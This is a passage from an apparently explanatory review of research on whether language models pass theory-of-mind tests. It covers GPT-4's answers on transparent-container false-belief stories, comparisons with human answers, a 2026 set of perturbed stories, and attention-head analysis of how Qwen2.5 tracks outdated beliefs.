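The large improvement came when the story said that Anna recognised what was inside. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer 251 times out of 280. Its reported accuracy rose in 13 of the 14 stories, so one or two odd stories cannot explain the gain.

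The last two versions test other reasons the added sentence might have helped. The sentence made the story longer and put more text between the label and the question, but a sentence of the same length about recognising the *label* raised accuracy only to 27%. It also described Anna's thoughts, but having her visualise the contents raised accuracy only to 56%. Pi and colleagues conclude that longer text and a mention of Anna's thoughts explain part of the gain, and that GPT-4's main difficulty was inferring that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds.

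This result is hard to explain if GPT-4 simply repeated the label. Similarity to familiar stories cannot explain GPT-4's success either, because the new version is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the version it failed.

### Did the added sentence give the answer away?

If Anna recognises what is inside, she knows that it is ice cream. The model no longer needs to work out what she can see, only to connect her delight with the food she has recognised. The same would be true if the container were opaque, so GPT-4 could have reached 90% without using the word "transparent".

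Two further versions of the story would help show what GPT-4 was doing. The first would keep the container opaque and say that Anna looks at it. The right answer would then be jam, so if GPT-4 chose ice cream more often than it did without the added words, it would be reacting to the mention of looking rather than to what Anna could see. The second would say that Anna looks into the transparent container but does not recognise what is inside. She would have to rely on the label, so a model that had merely connected "what is inside" with ice cream would answer wrongly.

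The comparison with the label is also not entirely neutral, because saying that Anna recognises what the container "says" draws attention back to the word "jam". This may explain why accuracy was lower than when she just looked at the container (27% against 40%). A better control edit would be that she recognises the shop the container came from. "Visualises" is ambiguous too, because someone who has just read "jam" might picture jam.

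Pi and colleagues preregistered the first comparisons, but designed the versions about recognising the label and visualising the contents only after seeing the 90%. OpenAI had withdrawn that version of GPT-3.5 by then, so they tested only GPT-4 on these. The differences are too large to be random noise, but the researchers chose which rival explanations to test after they knew the result, and could easily have overlooked others.

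Adding one inference at a time can also miss a cause. If a model infers neither that people can see through the container nor that Anna looks at it, supplying only one of these inferences may not change its answer. The two versions that explained "transparent" therefore do not show that GPT-4 understood transparency. Testing the added inferences in combination would be more informative.

Even if the diagnosis is right, researchers can disagree about what it means. Inferring that someone can see ice cream through plastic could be an auxiliary task demand, separate from reasoning about minds, since it depends on how containers and eyesight work. But knowing what someone has seen is also part of working out what they believe. Pi and colleagues accept both points and place GPT-4 between pattern matching and the robust human ability to reason about minds.

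### People also miss some of the altered stories

Pi and colleagues collected no human answers. The nearest evidence comes from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), in which 757 people answered questions about stories where an object is moved, including versions with four of Ullman's changes. About 50 people read each story, and each person read only one.

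In the original version of one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. In the transparent version, the containers are a clear plastic box and a glass-fronted cabinet, so Lucy could see the juice when she came back. According to the answer key, she should look in its new place, but people tended to say that she would look where she had left it. They made the same error, as judged by the key, when the juice was on the containers instead of in them. They agreed with the key more often when Mia told Lucy about the move in advance and when the question was about Mia.

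Strachan and colleagues point out that people did badly when Lucy could learn about the move only after coming home, and better when the belief in question already existed. One reason may be that the question "where will she look?" is ambiguous, since Lucy might walk straight to where she left the juice before noticing it elsewhere. Asking where she thinks the juice is after she has looked around the room would remove that ambiguity.

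GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the two versions that people failed. They differed from people only in also failing the version in which Mia told Lucy about the move. In Shapira and colleagues' moved-object stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 0% on both the transparent and the "on" versions. Most people might have given the same answers as GPT-4 on the altered versions, so the 0% scores don't necessarily show a complete breakdown.

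This study used stories about moved objects, but Pi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people also struggle with the transparent version of the unexpected-contents task, which is about mislabelled containers. There seem to be no published figures for how people answer Anna's story, so it is unclear whether they would do much better than GPT-4's 20%.

### Is it normal to read the label on a clear jar?

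People often read labels on clear containers, usually because they can't identify the contents by sight. Salt looks like sugar, and many sauces look alike. A reader who learns that Anna read the label may therefore assume that she needed to. Anna is also delighted right after reading it, which suggests that the label pleased her.

How well supported the expected answer is depends on what the container holds. In one of Kosinski's original stories, a bottle of beer is labelled "wine". If the bottle were clear glass, a pale beer could pass for white wine, and it would be sensible to trust the label. Saying that the character recognises the beer would then give the reader a new fact, so some of GPT-4's improvement might come from removing an ambiguity from the question.

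Pi and colleagues found noticeable differences in accuracy between stories but did not investigate them. A tester could ask people how easily they would recognise each food or drink by sight. If GPT-4 mostly failed on the items people found hard to recognise, ambiguity would be a good explanation. If it failed just as often on the easy ones, the missing inference would be more likely.

The stories would also be better if the wrong label made sense. For example, Anna could be looking for a button to mend a coat and find a clear jam jar full of buttons, with its old label still on. People often reuse jars this way, and nobody would mistake the buttons for jam. The story would still test whether the model follows what she sees, but the reader would not have to wonder why the label was wrong or why she was pleased.

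### Ten kinds of change in 2026

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote a larger set of stories by hand. They began with seven scenarios and made up to ten altered versions of each, using five of Ullman's kinds of change and five new ones. Each model answered once directly and once after stating the character's belief following every sentence. The table gives the average accuracy of six open models on the false-belief questions, for some of the changes:

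| Change | Direct answer | After stating beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| "On" replaces "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Character must infer the contents from hints about preferences | 37.6% | 25.5% |

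The unrelated details work as a control edit. They barely affected direct answers, so extra text alone does not explain why accuracy fell so far with transparent containers. When the models stated beliefs first, however, even unrelated details lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Stating beliefs helped most with the original stories and the trickster, but lowered accuracy for several other changes. In one story about hints, Esther receives a gift box that rattles as if it held small sweets. Her parents' card says they are sure she will like it, and she once told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should expect truffles, although the box contains liquorice. To infer this, a model has to combine facts from several sentences, and a mistake at one sentence may carry over to the next.

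The researchers had worked out by hand what the character should believe after each sentence, so they could check a model's stated beliefs against the correct ones. The correlation between a correct chain of beliefs and a correct final answer ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 across models. This approach could show which sentence first causes a model to make a mistake, without adding anything to the story. But a correlation does not prove that the stated beliefs produced the answer, since a harder story could cause errors in both.

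The results for individual models are imprecise. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 100% to 42.9% with transparent containers, or from 14 correct answers to 6, but its true accuracy on such stories could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 67%. Nickel and colleagues also say that a model has robust theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others know and believe) if it scores above 50% on all ten kinds of change. A model that guessed on 14 two-option questions would score above 50% about 40% of the time, so passing on any one kind of change is weak evidence of theory of mind, though a guessing model would rarely pass on all ten.

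They collected no human answers either, as they acknowledge. Transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on" were among the hardest changes for the models, and were also the two that led people to disagree with the answer key in Strachan and colleagues' stories. Some of the low scores may therefore come from questions that people would also get "wrong".

All six models date from 2023 or 2024. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report that newer models that reason before answering handle such changes better. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case models had been trained on the published ones, and tested models including GPT-5 and Claude. They think these models now find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

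### What happens inside a model

Editing a story shows which changes alter a model's answer, but researchers must infer from this what happened inside the model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5 14B, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, she sees the truck move, so her belief is out of date only in the first. For each attention head in turn, the researchers took its output while the model processed one story, inserted it while the model processed the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

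They found two largely separate groups of attention heads. Heads in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48 signalled whether Alice's belief still matched the world, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. Changing the earlier heads' signal altered whether the later heads attended to the truck's old location or its new one.

The same early heads did this job in tasks that did not involve minds. One task was about a photograph taken before or after the truck moved. Another used Python code, where `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that stays the same when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. In each case the model has to tell whether a record is out of date.

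To test whether the signal was shared, Sahin and colleagues measured how the heads' outputs differed between outdated and current photographs, then added that difference while the model read belief stories. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than adding the belief stories' own difference did. The difference from Python code had about three-quarters of the effect. In the photograph and code tasks, differences taken from other tasks had only 23% to 68% of the effect of each task's own difference.

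This is evidence against the idea that the model only recalls familiar false-belief stories, because the Python programs look nothing like them. It also shows that a model can pass the standard test largely with a general method for spotting outdated information. This bears on whether models compute their answers as people do, since brain-imaging studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. But the researchers did not rule out that other parts of the model deal only with beliefs, and they tested only simple stories in the standard form.

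The same technique could test SCALPEL's explanation directly. If a model never infers that Anna sees the ice cream, its "out of date" signal should be the same for a transparent container as for an opaque one, and turning the signal down should change its answer from "jam" to "ice cream". If the signal is already low but the model still answers "jam", the error occurs later, perhaps because the heads that retrieve the answer attend to the word on the label. Adding to the story that Anna recognises the contents should lower the signal in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

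Such an experiment would separate two causes that produce the same accuracy figures, but it could not show that "ice cream" is the right answer. If most people also answered "jam", the experiment would explain how the model arrives at an ordinary reading of the story.
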